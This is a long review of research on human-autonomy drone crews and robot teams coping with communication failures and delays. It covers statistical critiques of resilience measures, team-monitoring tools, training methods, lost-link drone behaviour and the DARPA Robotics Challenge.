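The first experiment tested 192 correlations without correcting for the number of tests. It found 32 that were significant at the usual 5% level, whereas about ten would be expected by chance if none of the relationships were real. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, would have required a p-value below 0.00026. Judging by the published figures, only the three correlations between vehicle entropy and efficiency in autonomy failures would clearly have met that threshold.

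Grimm and colleagues reply that such a strict correction would hide real effects. They focused instead on correlations of at least about 0.3, arguing that effect sizes hold up better than p-values when an experiment is repeated. In the first experiment, a cutoff of 0.3 leaves the same three correlations as the Bonferroni correction. In the second, it removes none of the significant correlations for the harder failures, because with 30 crews a correlation has to reach about 0.36 to be significant even without a correction.

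The second experiment produced 41 significant results, but about 29 would be expected by chance if all 96 combinations were tested for each of the six failures. The 17 results for the cyberattack are harder to attribute to chance, although many of them are near-duplicates. The three strongest results from the first experiment did not reappear for autonomy failures in the second, which had roughly a 70% chance of detecting them.

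The way the researchers set the limit for extreme values is a bigger problem for anyone building an alarm. They used the 99% interval of the values recorded during the failure itself, which requires knowing when the failure started and ended. They did this so that every failure would produce all three relaxation times, but it means that even a crew that never noticed the communication cut would get a time for its "peak", based on ordinary fluctuations. This could have hidden a real relationship in the communication cut, where the main difficulty was noticing the failure.

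The limit may also explain why the three relaxation times gave such similar results. If 1% of values lie outside it, a seven-minute failure contains only about four extreme seconds. Entropy over a two-minute window changes slowly, so those seconds are probably close together, which would make the initial, peak and end times almost the same. In the hybrid failure, their correlations with efficiency were −0.522, −0.522 and −0.524. These correlations are not evidence that starting to adapt, adapting fully and recovering are separate stages.

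A working alarm would need an entropy limit based on earlier flight, and it would have to work without any signal that a failure had begun. If routine entropy exceeded the limit 1% of the time, it would do so for 24 seconds of an uneventful 40-minute mission, in one burst or several. Grimm and colleagues describe the measures as promising for real-time use. That is fair, since the software can calculate entropy every second, but they didn't measure how many failures such an alarm would catch, how soon it would sound, or how often it would be wrong.

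The researchers also argue that the relaxation times have criterion validity, or agreement with an accepted measure of the same thing, because they correlate with the ground truth resilience score. But that score subtracts efficiency on the failure target, so anything that correlates negatively with that efficiency will tend to correlate positively with the score. In the hybrid failure, communication novelty had a correlation of −0.52 with efficiency and 0.51 with the resilience score, which is probably the same finding reported twice. The researchers had also said that a correlation in either direction would support their hypothesis, with a positive one indicating robustness and a negative one indicating recovery, which made the hypothesis easier to confirm.

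Other work adds little independent support. *Dynamical Analysis and Modeling of Team Resilience in Human-Autonomy Teams* (Grimm, 2020) is an earlier analysis of the same two experiments. Lematta, Graham and colleagues (2021) measured relaxation times in teams with simulated combat vehicles. When one vehicle could see only a short distance, one team's relaxation time was 278 seconds and another's was 841. But the researchers chose these two teams because one had responded well and the other badly, so the comparison illustrates the measure but does not test it.

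Lematta and colleagues also suggest monitoring teams before anything goes wrong. In both missions, short-term changes in how predictably members took turns tended to reverse in the better team but were close to random in the worse team. If this pattern held for many teams, a monitor could use it to identify fragile ones in advance, but this comparison covers only two teams, so the difference could easily be a coincidence.

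### Message flow, voices, eyes and brains

A simpler monitor would track only who talks to whom. Baker and colleagues describe a tool called REFLECT, in which an observer clicks on the sender and recipient of each message to map the team's communication. They used it to compare an Army crew and a Marine crew working with the same robotic vehicle. The Army crew's vehicle commander spoke only to the robotic vehicle's gunner, while the Marines tended to address the whole crew. The Army crew performed better and, on average, fired sooner, but it also had more experience with the task.

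By contrast, in a search-and-rescue simulation that Baker and colleagues cite, successful teams shared the talking more evenly than unsuccessful ones. An alarm for uneven communication would have worked there, but it would have wrongly flagged the better of the two vehicle crews. They also cite a 2018 review that found performance was more closely related to the quality of communication than to its frequency, which is a problem for any monitor that only counts messages.

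They identify a similar limit in an earlier version of the dynamical method. It detected when an experimenter interrupted a drone crew's normal communication but could not identify the cause, and a routine change in the task might have produced the same signal. Voice analysis is also ambiguous. Pitch tends to rise with emotion, but a team may speak loudly because it is frustrated, the channel is poor, or the room is noisy.

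Eye and brain measures might reveal strain before it affects the team's results. *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (Qin, Lee and Sajda, 2025) compared 10 all-human teams of three with 12 teams in which two people worked with "Alice", supposedly an AI but actually an experimenter who knew the task well and spoke in a disguised voice. Each team steered a spacecraft through rings in virtual reality. One member controlled left and right movement, another controlled up and down, and the third controlled speed.

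The teams with Alice passed through fewer rings. Their human members had wider pupils, which the researchers interpret as higher arousal, and blinked more often, which they interpret as either lower engagement or higher mental load. A blink counter can't distinguish a bored photographer, who may need more to do, from an overloaded one, who needs less.

The brain recordings gave less clear results. The researchers measured how closely the activity of two human members matched in four frequency bands, and found a significant difference between the two kinds of team in only one. In that band, the match was closer in the teams with Alice, which performed worse, even though the researchers suggest that closer matching could be a marker of good teamwork. They suggest the closer match in these teams may reflect extra effort to compensate for the AI.

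Teams with Alice also spoke less often and for less time than all-human teams, so a silence alarm calibrated on all-human teams could go off repeatedly for a human-AI team that was working normally. In some trials, the researchers banned communication, and neither kind of team performed significantly worse than when its members could talk freely, so silence was a poor sign of trouble, at least in this task.

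The setup may explain part of the difference. The human-AI teams had only two ordinary participants, Alice used a monitor instead of a headset, and the all-human teams took part in an earlier phase of the experiment. The study also compared averages for two kinds of team, so it doesn't show whether measuring pupils, blinks or silence could reveal that a particular team was about to fail.

Trouble can also make people communicate more. In the gas-leak search with real robots, participants who lost contact sent about twice as many messages per minute as those who didn't. A monitor would therefore need a baseline for each team and task, and would have to treat both unusual silence and unusual activity as possible signs of a bad link.

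### Monitors from 2025 and 2026

More recent monitors try to predict what a team will do. A convincing test would set the alarm rule in advance, then apply it to new teams as they work. The studies below meet parts of that standard.

*TRIBE* (Jalal-Kamali, Gurney and colleagues, 2026) analyzed what people said in 222 transcripts from 111 three-person teams that had searched for victims in the game Minecraft. Software identified 12 recurring topics from the words used, then sorted the transcripts into eight groups by their mix of topics. The groups' average scores ranged from 421 to 635.

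From the first tenth of a transcript, the software correctly predicted which group the whole transcript would fall into 47% of the time, compared with about 16% for always guessing the largest group. Accuracy rose to 76% with 30% of the transcript and 90% with half of it. These figures don't measure how accurately the software predicted failure. The whole transcript also included the part the software had already analyzed, and the researchers had defined the topics and groups using the same 222 transcripts.

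Even perfectly predicting a team's group would give only a rough idea of its score, because the groups accounted for 18.5% of the variation in scores. A revised version of the software raised this to about 25%. Some of that may reflect practice, since most groups were mostly first attempts or mostly second attempts. The worst group was an even mix of the two, which makes it a better candidate for an alarm.

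The researchers also asked Llama 3.3, an open language model from 2024, to label the groups. It labeled the worst group "Good Communication" until they gave it the scores. Current models are far more capable, so this result is weak evidence about whether a language model could do this job now.

*Predicting Team Performance from Communications in Simulated Search-and-Rescue* (Jalal-Kamali, Gurney and Pynadath, 2025) had already proposed how an AI adviser might use such predictions. The adviser would check the team after 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% of the mission, and intervene if the team seemed to be in a low-scoring group and other measures weren't improving. The researchers did not run this procedure with live teams.

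Six other AI advisers did intervene while the Minecraft teams were working. *TRIBE* examined whether each team's communication then moved toward a higher- or lower-scoring group. For five of the advisers, slightly more interventions preceded a decline than an improvement. For the sixth, improvements followed 26 of its 80 interventions (32.5%) and declines followed 16 (20%), but chance could produce that difference. The sixth adviser's teams were also weaker on average, so they had more room to improve. Two of the *TRIBE* researchers had helped to build this adviser.

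Teams with no adviser were the most likely to be in the high-scoring groups. The researchers attribute this to stronger teams being assigned to that condition. But they judged a team's strength from its communication during the mission, after any advice had begun to affect it, so they can't rule out that the advice made some teams worse.

*TRIBE* predicts a team's general pattern of communication. Another approach is to infer what each member believes about the plan. According to *Shared Understanding in Human-AI Teams* (2026), Seo and colleagues did this in 2021 for simulated healthcare teams. They used a model of the task and the members' observed actions to infer when members had different ideas of what the team was doing. In a drone crew, such a monitor might detect that the photographer is preparing a second picture while the pilot is turning toward the next target. This warning would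 be more useful than a rise in entropy because it would identify what the crew needed to discuss. But the monitor would need a good model of how each member acts under each plan, and late position reports could make a crew that agrees seem to disagree.

*ANCHOR* (Romero, 2026) comes closer to testing an alarm. It used recordings of 17 four-person teams who wore mixed-reality headsets while sorting images into categories. Every 16 seconds, the model took in how long each person had spoken, which pairs had looked at the same image and which had stood close together. It then forecast the next few minutes. Romero tested the model on each team in turn after fitting it to the other 16.

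The clearest results were for "conversation collapse", when nearly all the talking comes from one person. The model 85% of the time assigned a higher risk to a moment before a collapse than to a healthy moment, where guessing would give 50%. With the alarm set to go off at 20% of healthy moments, it caught 74% of collapses, with an average warning of 31 seconds. A much simpler forecast, the average of the team's recent behavior, caught 68% with 32 seconds of warning, so recent behavior alone provided most of the benefit.

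That alarm rate is one false alarm per 80 seconds of healthy teamwork, or about 30 in a 40-minute drone mission. Romero considers it suitable for a facilitator's display, but a navigator would probably start ignoring it. Many alarms would also be for problems that teams correct themselves. When a team departed from its usual pattern, only about 24% of the departure remained after 32 seconds.

The teams were all human, and their links worked normally. Romero also defined a collapse by how people talked, not by how well they did the task. In a drone crew, the navigator may do nearly all the talking for half a minute just to send a list of restrictions. The 85% accuracy also fell to about 75% under a stricter or looser definition of a collapse.

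Romero then simulated a system that would prompt the team when the model forecast trouble. In the simulation, each prompt removed 2.2 times as much collapse and loss of shared focus as a prompt given on a fixed schedule. The recorded sessions contained no prompts, so Romero had to assume how strongly people would respond to one.

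## Which training and communication habits help people recover?

Once a crew knows that something is wrong, it still has to get the right information to the right person, often by an unfamiliar route. The best evidence on how to prepare people for this comes from the 30-crew experiment at Arizona State, which compared three kinds of training. *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (Johnson, Demir and colleagues, 2021) found that practice in sharing information early helped crews deal with a misbehaving pilot, but didn't measurably help them get around a broken display or a communication cut.

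### Three ways to train a drone crew

Ten crews received each kind of training, which consisted of a 30-minute slideshow and a 40-minute practice mission:

- Control training covered the basic tasks and how to exchange information about a target.
- Coordination training added slides on what information each member could see. In the practice mission, the pilot sent or requested information about a target after 20 seconds instead of 60. The researchers hoped that the other two members would pick up the habit, an effect called entrainment.
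- Trust-calibration training warned people that the pilot was still in development, made mistakes and needed persistence. In the practice mission the pilot was slow to respond, and a researcher told people to send the message again.

At 200 knots, an aircraft covers about 2.2 nautical miles in the 40 seconds that coordination training saved. A hidden experimenter played the pilot and returned to the standard script for the five scored missions, so any lasting difference had to come from the two participants.

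| Measure | Coordination training against control | Calibration training against control |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy failures overcome | More (p = 0.024) | No improvement |
| Automation failures overcome | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Target processing efficiency | Higher (p = 0.007) | No significant difference (p = 0.173) |
| Anticipation ratio | Higher (p = 0.030) | No significant difference (p = 0.517) |
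| Trust in the pilot after the last mission | No significant difference (p = 0.164) | Higher (p = 0.002) |

The anticipation ratio is the number of messages that provide information divided by the number that request it. *Training and verbal communications in human autonomy teaming*, an earlier report on the same three kinds of training, found that all three groups made requests equally often, so the coordination-trained crews had a higher ratio because they volunteered more information. Their advantage appeared to shrink over time in that analysis, but Johnson and colleagues found that it did not change significantly from mission to mission (p = 0.131). Nobody tested the crews again weeks later.

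The p-value makes the efficiency result look more certain than it is, because the test treated about 1,000 target scores from only 30 crews as separate observations. Coordination-trained crews were also not significantly more efficient than calibration-trained ones (p = 0.160).

The researchers expected coordination training to help with automation failures and calibration training to help with autonomy failures. Neither prediction held, and coordination training unexpectedly helped with autonomy failures. That benefit is plausible, since a pilot that has misunderstood an altitude needs someone to send the right one promptly, but the finding needs to be replicated.

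The lack of improvement in overcoming automation failures matters most for crews with a bad link, because the researchers counted the communication cut as an automation failure. Crews were significantly less likely to overcome the automation failure in mission 4, the communication cut, than the one in mission 2, a display fault (p = 0.002). The photographer saw an error message after every attempt to write to the pilot, so noticing the cut can't have been the only difficulty. Someone also had to think of sending messages through the navigator, and the navigator had to take on the extra work. Johnson and colleagues suggest that coordination training made crews faster at their routine exchanges but gave them no practice at new ones.

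### Why steadier trust did not improve performance

Calibration-trained crews rated the statement "I trusted the pilot" about the same after the first and last missions, despite the failures in between. A longer questionnaire about the pilot's ability, benevolence and integrity showed no significant difference between the groups (p = 0.214), so the training may have changed people's overall impression of the pilot without changing their detailed opinions.

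Even a real effect on trust might not have helped, because only the pilot could fly the aircraft. People who doubted the pilot had to keep working with it or give up on the target. Trust affects performance more when people have a choice, such as between accepting the pilot's route and sending another drone. A crew can also expect mistakes without knowing how to correct them. Coordination-trained crews trusted the pilot less by the end, but they had practiced sending the information it needed.

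Trust can also stay steady but be poorly calibrated, meaning it doesn't match how reliable a teammate is. The researchers didn't compare people's trust ratings with the pilot's reliability. During the cyberattack, a crew whose trust never fell could have followed the hijacked pilot into danger. *Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate* (Bhatti, Demir and colleagues, 2021) cites an earlier study in which crews with moderate trust recovered better from autonomy failures than crews with very high or very low trust.

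Bhatti and colleagues also analyzed the 30 crews and found that after failures began, the two people trusted each other more and volunteered more information to each other, but trusted the pilot less and volunteered less to it. If the photographer loses contact with the pilot, a closer bond with the navigator could help. But if the pilot has misunderstood something, sending it less information is likely to make the problem worse. The researchers compared one mission without failures with later missions that had them, so practice and tiredness may also have contributed to these changes.

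### What better crews did during failures

*Communication Strategies in Human-Autonomy Teams During Technological Failures* covers the 22 crews in the other Arizona State experiment, who had no special coordination training. The researchers classed eight crews as high-performing, seven as medium and seven as low, based on mission score, efficiency and failures overcome. They then counted how often members volunteered information and how often they requested it.

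| Messages per minute | Routine flight | Automation failure | Autonomy failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information volunteered, high-performing crews | 1.18 | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| Information volunteered, medium-performing crews | 1.12 | 1.43 | 1.57 |
| Information volunteered, low-performing crews | 0.94 | 1.42 | 1.50 |
| Requests, high-performing crews | 0.81 | 1.22 | 1.63 |
| Requests, medium-performing crews | 0.68 | 1.04 | 1.26 |
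| Requests, low-performing crews | 0.85 | 1.35 | 1.39 |

All crews communicated more during failures, but high-performing crews increased their communication most when the pilot itself was at fault. Low-performing crews reacted to both kinds of failure in much the same way. The total number of chat messages didn't differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.80), so a monitor that only counted messages would have missed this difference in how they responded.

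High-performing crews made more requests than medium-performing ones during autonomy failures, although the researchers had expected good crews to replace requests with volunteered information, which takes fewer messages. A likely reason is that when the autonomous pilot behaves oddly, someone first has to find out what it is trying to do, whereas when a screen goes blank, everyone knows what is missing and a teammate can simply send it. During automation failures, low-performing crews made the most requests, so frequent requests weren't always a good sign.

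Crews switched to the briefer style, volunteering more information and asking for less, only when the hardest display fault and the hardest pilot fault occurred in the same mission. The researchers suggest that this left more attention for flying and photography, so brevity may help most when a crew has several problems at once.

These rates don't show that communicating more causes recovery. The researchers divided the number of messages by the time a crew spent on the failure, so solving the failure quickly raises the rate. A crew that sends six useful messages in three minutes has a rate of 2.0 a minute, while one that sends six in four minutes has a rate of 1.5. That difference is close to the gap between high- and low-performing crews. The fault itself also produced some requests, because in one autonomy failure the scripted pilot kept asking the same question.

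Lematta (2019), in *Exploratory Team Cognition and Resilience in Human Agent Teaming*, studied message variety in 19 of these crews. The study excluded routine messages about targets and counted any other message as unique if its content, sender or recipient was new for that crew. High-performing crews averaged 45.6 unique messages per mission, compared with 22.5 for middle-performing crews. Trying new exchanges might help a crew discover, for example, that the navigator can relay a request.

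However, low-performing crews sent 36.5, so variety alone doesn't distinguish good crews from bad ones. The overall difference (p = 0.053) was significant only under Lematta's lenient threshold of 0.10, and the high-performing group had just five crews. Some crews may have tried new exchanges because they were adapting well, and others because nothing was working.

### Practicing with interruptions

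If crews struggle with a cut because they have only practiced their normal routine, one remedy is perturbation training, in which an instructor interrupts or restricts the team's usual coordination so that members have to find other ways to work together. The Association for Psychological Science's *Better Teamwork Comes From Facing Challenges* describes it as "jostling" a team into new patterns. For the drone crew, an instructor might block messages from the photographer to the pilot for five minutes, then restore them and hide the navigator's map.

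*Training adaptive teams* (2010) compared this method with cross-training and procedural training in 26 all-human teams that flew nine simulated drone missions. In cross-training, members learn about each other's jobs to build shared knowledge. Procedural training, the more traditional approach, teaches the team a standard way to do the task. Three of the missions tested how well the teams adapted to new situations.

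Perturbation-trained teams significantly outperformed the others in two of the three tests. Cross-trained teams had the highest average score in one test and gained more shared knowledge about teamwork, but they were not the most adaptable overall. Procedurally trained teams adapted least. The researchers' explanation is that perturbation training exposes a team to the variety of coordination it will need later, whereas a fixed procedure gives it only one pattern.

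The experiment had about nine teams per method, too few to measure these advantages precisely, and none of the teams had an autonomous member. A human pilot can suggest a new route for messages or guess why the photographer has gone quiet. The scripted pilot at Arizona State could do neither, so its teammates would have had to find the solution themselves. Johnson and colleagues recommend combining perturbation training with their own two methods, but they did not test the combination. A test would need to use failures the crews hadn't practiced, because otherwise they could do well just by memorizing the solution.

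### Conversations across a long delay

Spaceflight researchers have studied a more regular problem, in which every message arrives, but late. People answer a question after the conversation has moved on, or two instructions cross on the way. The NASA review *Assessment of the State of Communication Delay Research* (Karasinski, Landon and colleagues, 2025) found 15 spaceflight-relevant studies that measured the effects of delay, but only four of them tested ways to reduce the harm.

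Mosier and Fischer (2023), in *Meeting the Challenge of Transmission Delay*, tested communication protocols with 24 teams of three. Members worked remotely, by voice or text, on simulated failures in a spacecraft's life-support system, and only some teams received the protocols and training in them. To develop such protocols, the researchers had students work through two 90-minute simulations, one with a delay and one without, according to a San Francisco State University news article. The protocols help people track which conversation a message belongs to and the order in which messages were sent. In a drone crew, a navigator using them might write "Target 6 altitude, sent 14:03, replaces 14:02". If the older message then arrived last, the pilot would know to ignore it.

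Teams with the protocols had fewer problems maintaining a shared understanding and were less likely to split related information across messages, but they did not have fewer miscommunications. A clear label can show which target a message concerns, but it can't correct a wrong altitude or clarify an ambiguous instruction.

Mosier and Fischer also tried the protocols in space-mission simulations, where most people followed them. Karasinski and colleagues reported that trained crew members rated their communication with mission control about as highly on days with a delay as on days without one, while untrained crew members rated it considerably lower on delayed days. These ratings are opinions about communication and don't measure how well people did their work. Mission controllers described badly performed tasks, poor compliance with procedures and time-consuming extra help, so good ratings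 from the crew could hide problems at mission control's end.

In another simulation in the NASA review, people had to pass messages through teammates. Four out of five messages reached their destination without a delay, but only one in five did with a delay of 180 seconds. A delay doesn't delete messages, so people probably forgot to forward them, considered them out of date or ran out of time. A drone crew that plans to use a relay during a communication cut should agree in advance that the navigator will forward every request and report back when the pilot has received it.

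The choice between voice and text also matters. In a 2014 laboratory experiment that Karasinski and colleagues summarize, message delays slowed teams' repairs of system failures, mainly when the teams used voice. Text leaves a record that people can reread when an answer arrives minutes later. Teams without a delay also appeared to make more incorrect repairs, so waiting may sometimes encourage people to think before they act.

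In a simulated deep-space habitat, researchers combined communication protocols with new software tools and displays. This reduced workload and made coordination easier, but the flight controllers' workload still rose as the communication delay increased. Because the researchers tested the tools and protocols together, it's unclear how much each contributed.

Most of the 15 studies used one-way delays of 50 seconds or more, to represent missions to Mars or near-Earth asteroids. Only two covered delays under 15 seconds. The protocols are therefore most relevant to a drone crew that exchanges messages in short windows between long outages. On a link with a delay of only a second or two, adding a topic and time to every message may take more effort than it saves.

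### How a robot should speak when replies are late

An autonomous teammate's communication style also affects how much harm a delay does. In *Worth the Wait*, Sousa Silva, Lieng and colleagues studied 60 people who played a computer game that used up resources gathered by a real robot in another room. Every 50 seconds, the robot considered switching to a different resource. Depending on the condition, it announced its decision, asked for approval or asked the person to choose from several options. The robot could always make the best choice without an answer.

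The researchers added a delay of 0, 5 or 10 seconds, which lengthened each exchange by about three times that amount. The table shows the average time to finish the game, followed by how people rated the robot as a teammate on a scale of 1 to 5.

| What the robot did | No delay | 5 seconds | 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked the person to choose | 434 s, 4.13 | 556 s, 4.08 | 651 s, 3.83 |
| Asked for approval | 395 s, 4.05 | 534 s, 3.88 | 589 s, 3.10 |
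| Announced its decision | 376 s, 3.93 | 430 s, 3.45 | 495 s, 2.33 |

Asking people to choose took 58 seconds longer than announcing a decision when there was no delay, and 156 seconds longer with a 10-second delay. But with the longest delay, people's opinion of a robot that asked them to choose fell only slightly, while their opinion of one that announced its decisions fell sharply. Neither the delay nor the robot's way of speaking changed how mentally demanding people found the game.

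Sousa Silva and colleagues conclude that asking questions protects the robot's standing as a teammate when there is a delay. The average ratings support this more clearly than their statistical analysis does. The Bayes factor for whether the effect of questions on ratings depended on the delay was 0.90, so the data were about equally likely whether it did or not. The evidence that people preferred questions overall was much stronger.

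The robot also stood idle while it waited for an answer. If it had kept gathering resources, its questions would have wasted less time. Earlier work without a delay had found that unnecessary questions improved people's awareness of what a robot was doing, but this experiment didn't measure awareness. A drone pilot could reasonably ask the navigator which target to visit next if it had several minutes to spare, but with 30 seconds left before a turn, it would do better to announce its choice.

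### Coaching while the mission is under way

Coordination training was a form of coaching, although the pilot never gave explicit advice. Johnson and colleagues based it on the earlier experiment, in which crews did best when the pilot was an experienced experimenter who prompted teammates for information throughout the missions. They limited the prompting to a single practice mission. The extra sharing may fade, so an autonomous pilot could keep prompting its teammates during real missions, but the 30-crew experiment didn't test that.

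Results for direct advice have been less encouraging so far. None of the six AI advisers that worked with the Minecraft search teams clearly improved communication, and the study of teams in mixed-reality headsets only simulated how people would respond to prompts.

The content of a prompt probably matters as much as its timing. During a communications cut, "Your team is communicating poorly" would give a photographer little to work with. "The pilot is not receiving your messages, so send them through the navigator" would give the photographer the solution that crews had trouble finding. To give that advice, the software would need to know which link had failed and which routes still worked. It would also have to run on the ground, because software aboard the drone might not be able to reach the people who needed the advice.

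### Habits for a poor link

The evidence behind common advice varies widely, and even the tested habits mostly come from experiments on working or uniformly delayed links.

| Habit | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Send information before anyone requests it | Tested | Training in it helped drone crews with autonomy failures, but not measurably with automation failures |
| Keep track of topics and the order of messages | Tested as part of a protocol | Fewer problems with shared understanding, but no fewer miscommunications |
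| Relay messages through a third member | Tested as a task, not as a trained habit | It solves the drone crews' communication cut, but most relayed messages failed in a simulation with a long delay |
| Repeat messages to an agent that doesn't respond | Tested as part of calibration training | No improvement over control training |
| Read instructions back | Recommended | A standard practice in air traffic control that the drone-crew experiments did not test |
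| Agree on check-in times | Recommended | The drone-crew experiments did not test it |
| Ask fuller questions and anticipate the follow-up | Recommended | Suggestions from space station crews |
| Use simple wording and hold structured debriefs | Recommended | Advice from researchers who study space crews |

The trade publication I-Connect007 reported the station crews' suggestions and said that crews also wanted delays included in their training. The advice on wording and debriefs comes from a researcher quoted by MSUToday (2026), Michigan State University's news service. The advice is sensible, but neither article reports a test of how much these habits improve performance.

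Volunteered information is more likely to get through a poor link than requested information because it takes one message instead of two, an advantage the experiments didn't measure. If the link loses each message independently with probability p, a volunteered message arrives with probability 1 − p, but a request and its answer both arrive with probability (1 − p)². At 30% loss, those probabilities are 70% and 49%. A request also takes a full round trip. However, someone who asks a question knows when no answer has come, while a navigator who volunteers a restriction may never learn that the message was lost.

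Reading an instruction back solves that problem. If the pilot replies "1,500 feet for target 6", the navigator knows that the message arrived and can check that the pilot understood it. This could expose the autonomy failure in which the pilot applied the wrong altitude, if the pilot had misunderstood the instruction rather than flown it wrongly. A hijacked pilot could repeat the instruction correctly and then ignore it. With a one-way delay of 10 seconds, the navigator would hear a mistake 20 seconds after sending the instruction, and the correction would take another 10 seconds to arrive. Reading back is therefore better suited to instructions for the next target than to urgent turns.

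Agreed check-in times limit how long a failure can go unnoticed. If the crew checks in every five minutes, a failure at a random moment will go unnoticed for two and a half minutes on average, assuming the check-ins get through. More frequent check-ins shorten the wait but interrupt people more often. The crew also has to decide beforehand what to do after a missed check-in. If the photographer misses a call and tries to reach the pilot through the navigator while the pilot switches to a backup channel, each may miss the other's attempt to restore contact.

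## What should the machines do alone, and when does human intervention help?

The crew has to decide before takeoff what the drone will do if the pilot loses contact with it. The right choice depends on why the link failed, how long it may stay down and what the drone is doing at the time.

### What an agent can do without a link

| Behavior | Suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Hold position or circle | A short outage in a safe place | Fuel runs down, and inside a jammed area the link may never return |
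| Return to base | A long outage or low fuel | The drone abandons the task, and the stored route or landing site may no longer be safe |
| Continue the last task | Complete instructions that are unlikely to change | The drone carries out orders that people have since canceled |
| Move to regain the link | A signal blocked by terrain or distance | The drone uses fuel, and may cross another aircraft's path or reveal itself |
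| Follow a pre-agreed plan | An outage the team could foresee | Members may have different versions of the plan, or an enemy may predict it |

Software faults can make it dangerous for a drone to hold position or return home when it loses its link, though these seem the safest responses. *Mission (Im)Possible* (2026) describes flaws in open-source drone autopilots. In one, an operator pauses a mission to avoid an obstacle and the drone's mode changes to hold, but the drone may keep flying toward the obstacle. In another, a drone can return to a home position inside a no-fly zone. A test of lost-link behavior should therefore track where the drone goes as well as which mode it reports.

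Continuing the last task gets riskier as the outage goes on. Suppose the navigator changes the plan at random moments, on average once every 20 minutes. The chance that the pilot's copy is still correct after t minutes is

P(unchanged) = e^(−t/20).

That is 78% after five minutes and 37% after 20. An outdated plan may only waste a photograph, but the consequences are far worse when an armed drone finishes an attack after jamming cuts its link.

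A drone can move to restore a link that a hill or the horizon has blocked. By the usual approximation, a radio signal reaches about 1.23 × (√h₁ + √h₂) nautical miles over smooth ground, where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the two antennas in feet. With a 30-foot ground antenna, climbing from 1,000 to 2,000 feet extends the range from about 46 nautical miles to 62. Climbing is less useful against a jammer, because it can also give the jammer a clearer path to the drone. Another aircraft can instead move into position to relay the signal. *A Survey of Medical Drones* (2026) describes research on teams of aircraft that fly only to relay messages.

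A plan agreed in advance can combine these behaviors in stages. In *Integrated Guidance and Control of a Mother-Child UAV-UGV System for Cooperative Missions* (2026), a drone returning to its carrier vehicle keeps estimating the carrier's position during a short gap in communication, but abandons the landing if the information gets too old. The three-seat crew's pilot could finish the current photograph, then climb to look for a signal, and fly to a meeting point if it finds none.

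The people also need to know the plan, or they may undo it. *Planning for Mission Efficiency, Robustness, and Resilience for Unmanned Autonomous Systems* (2026) simulates a strategy where surviving drones fly again to cover the routes of drones that did not return. If a missing drone has only lost its communications link, the replacement could meet it on the same route. According to the paper, an adversary may also notice drones repeatedly using a route and prepare for the next one. Varying the meeting points would help, as long as everyone has the current list.

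### Where to keep the mission

An agent can continue without its supervisor only if the part of the system still running has the mission. In the tests in *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026), a server held the mission, separate from the client program that gave the instructions. A scripted client with no AI model started a 37.8-minute survey and then disappeared for four minutes, and the drone still completed all 19 mission items. In another run, the researchers killed the client mid-survey, and the drone reached 27 of 28 items.

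When a language model supervised a long mission, three of nine trials passed. With so few trials, the true success rate could plausibly be from about 12% to 65%. The results don't show that interruptions caused the failures, because the runs with absent clients used no model. They support storing the mission where it can continue if the supervisor is lost. For a drone under jamming, that means aboard the aircraft, because a server on the ground would lose contact with it too.

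### Reconnecting

When the link returns, it may last only a few seconds, so the order of messages matters. A sensible order for the pilot is:

1. Its position, fuel, faults and next action, especially if that action can't be undone.
2. The number of the last command it received, and which targets it has finished.
3. Small versions of its photographs, followed by the full files.

At 9,600 bits per second, a 100-byte status report takes less than a tenth of a second to send, but a two-megabyte photograph takes 28 minutes. If the drone sends the photograph first, the link may fail again before the navigator learns that the drone is low on fuel.

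Robots can also stay where they have a link until they have finished exchanging data. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) describes search robots that drive toward their base until they have uploaded and downloaded everything. One robot can deliver another's data on the same trip, and any robot can take over exploration that another left unfinished.

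The two sides then have to reconcile what they did while apart. Suppose the link fails at 14:05. At 14:08 the navigator decides that target 7 should come after target 9, but at 14:10 the pilot, still using the old plan, photographs target 7. If the ground's plan replaces the pilot's at 14:15, the drone will visit target 7 again. If the pilot's plan replaces the ground's, any other changes the navigator made will be lost.

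A better rule is to take completed actions from the drone's log and future orders from the ground's latest plan. The crew should keep the observation with the newest timestamp, not the one that arrived last. If two timestamps are close but the reports disagree, someone should check before deleting either.

The autopilot should also switch to the new plan in one step, after receiving all of it. Otherwise, its parts can work from different data. *Mission (Im)Possible* reports that when an operator changes the altitude of the home position during a flight, one part of the PX4 autopilot can keep using figures based on the old altitude while another checks the waypoint against the new one.

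The crew also has to agree on who is in charge during the changeover. The pilot can keep control until the navigator has seen the pilot's current state and the pilot has acknowledged the new plan. Orders queued during the outage should have an expiry time or a condition, such as "only if target 7 is still unfinished". Each handover can also have a higher number than the last. If the photographer takes over from a navigator who has lost contact, the pilot rejects any command with a lower number, even if it comes from a genuine teammate.

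### The DARPA Robotics Challenge

DARPA, the US defense research agency, ran a competition that tested how people and robots share work over a bad communications link. The Trials were held in 2013 and the Finals in June 2015. The robots are long out of date, but few other events have compared so many teams under the same communication limits. At the Finals, each robot had eight tasks based on a disaster, including driving a car, opening a door, turning a valve, cutting a hole in a wall and climbing stairs.

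Each robot had two logical links to its operators, according to *Degrading the Network at the DARPA Robotics Finals* by IWL, the company that supplied the network emulators. One was always on and carried commands and basic status in both directions at up to 9,600 bits per second. The other carried images and 3D scans to the operators at 300 megabits per second. Once the robot was inside the building, where it had four of its tasks, the fast link worked only in one-second bursts separated by blackouts of up to 30 seconds. The blackouts became shorter as the run continued and stopped after 45 minutes.

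With 30-second blackouts, the operators' latest image was about 15 seconds old on average. Some teams made each image or scan small enough to send in a third of a second, so at least one would fit in a burst. Others sent small probe messages to detect a burst and then used the slow link to tell the robot to start sending.

For *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals*, Norton, Ober and colleagues (2017) watched all 23 teams' robots on the course and observed the control rooms of the 20 teams that allowed it. They compared each team's methods with its attempts, times and serious incidents. Teams tended to do better when they balanced the work between operator and robot, and when their displays combined data from several sensors and could show it from different viewpoints.

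Boston Engineering, the company that led the evaluation, reported that success did not depend on how much autonomy a team used. On rough ground, for example, some operators matched a virtual model of the terrain to the robot's scan. The robot proposed footsteps, the operator corrected them, and the robot kept its balance while walking. The operator interpreted the scene, which robots did poorly at the time, and the robot handled movements too fast to control over the link.

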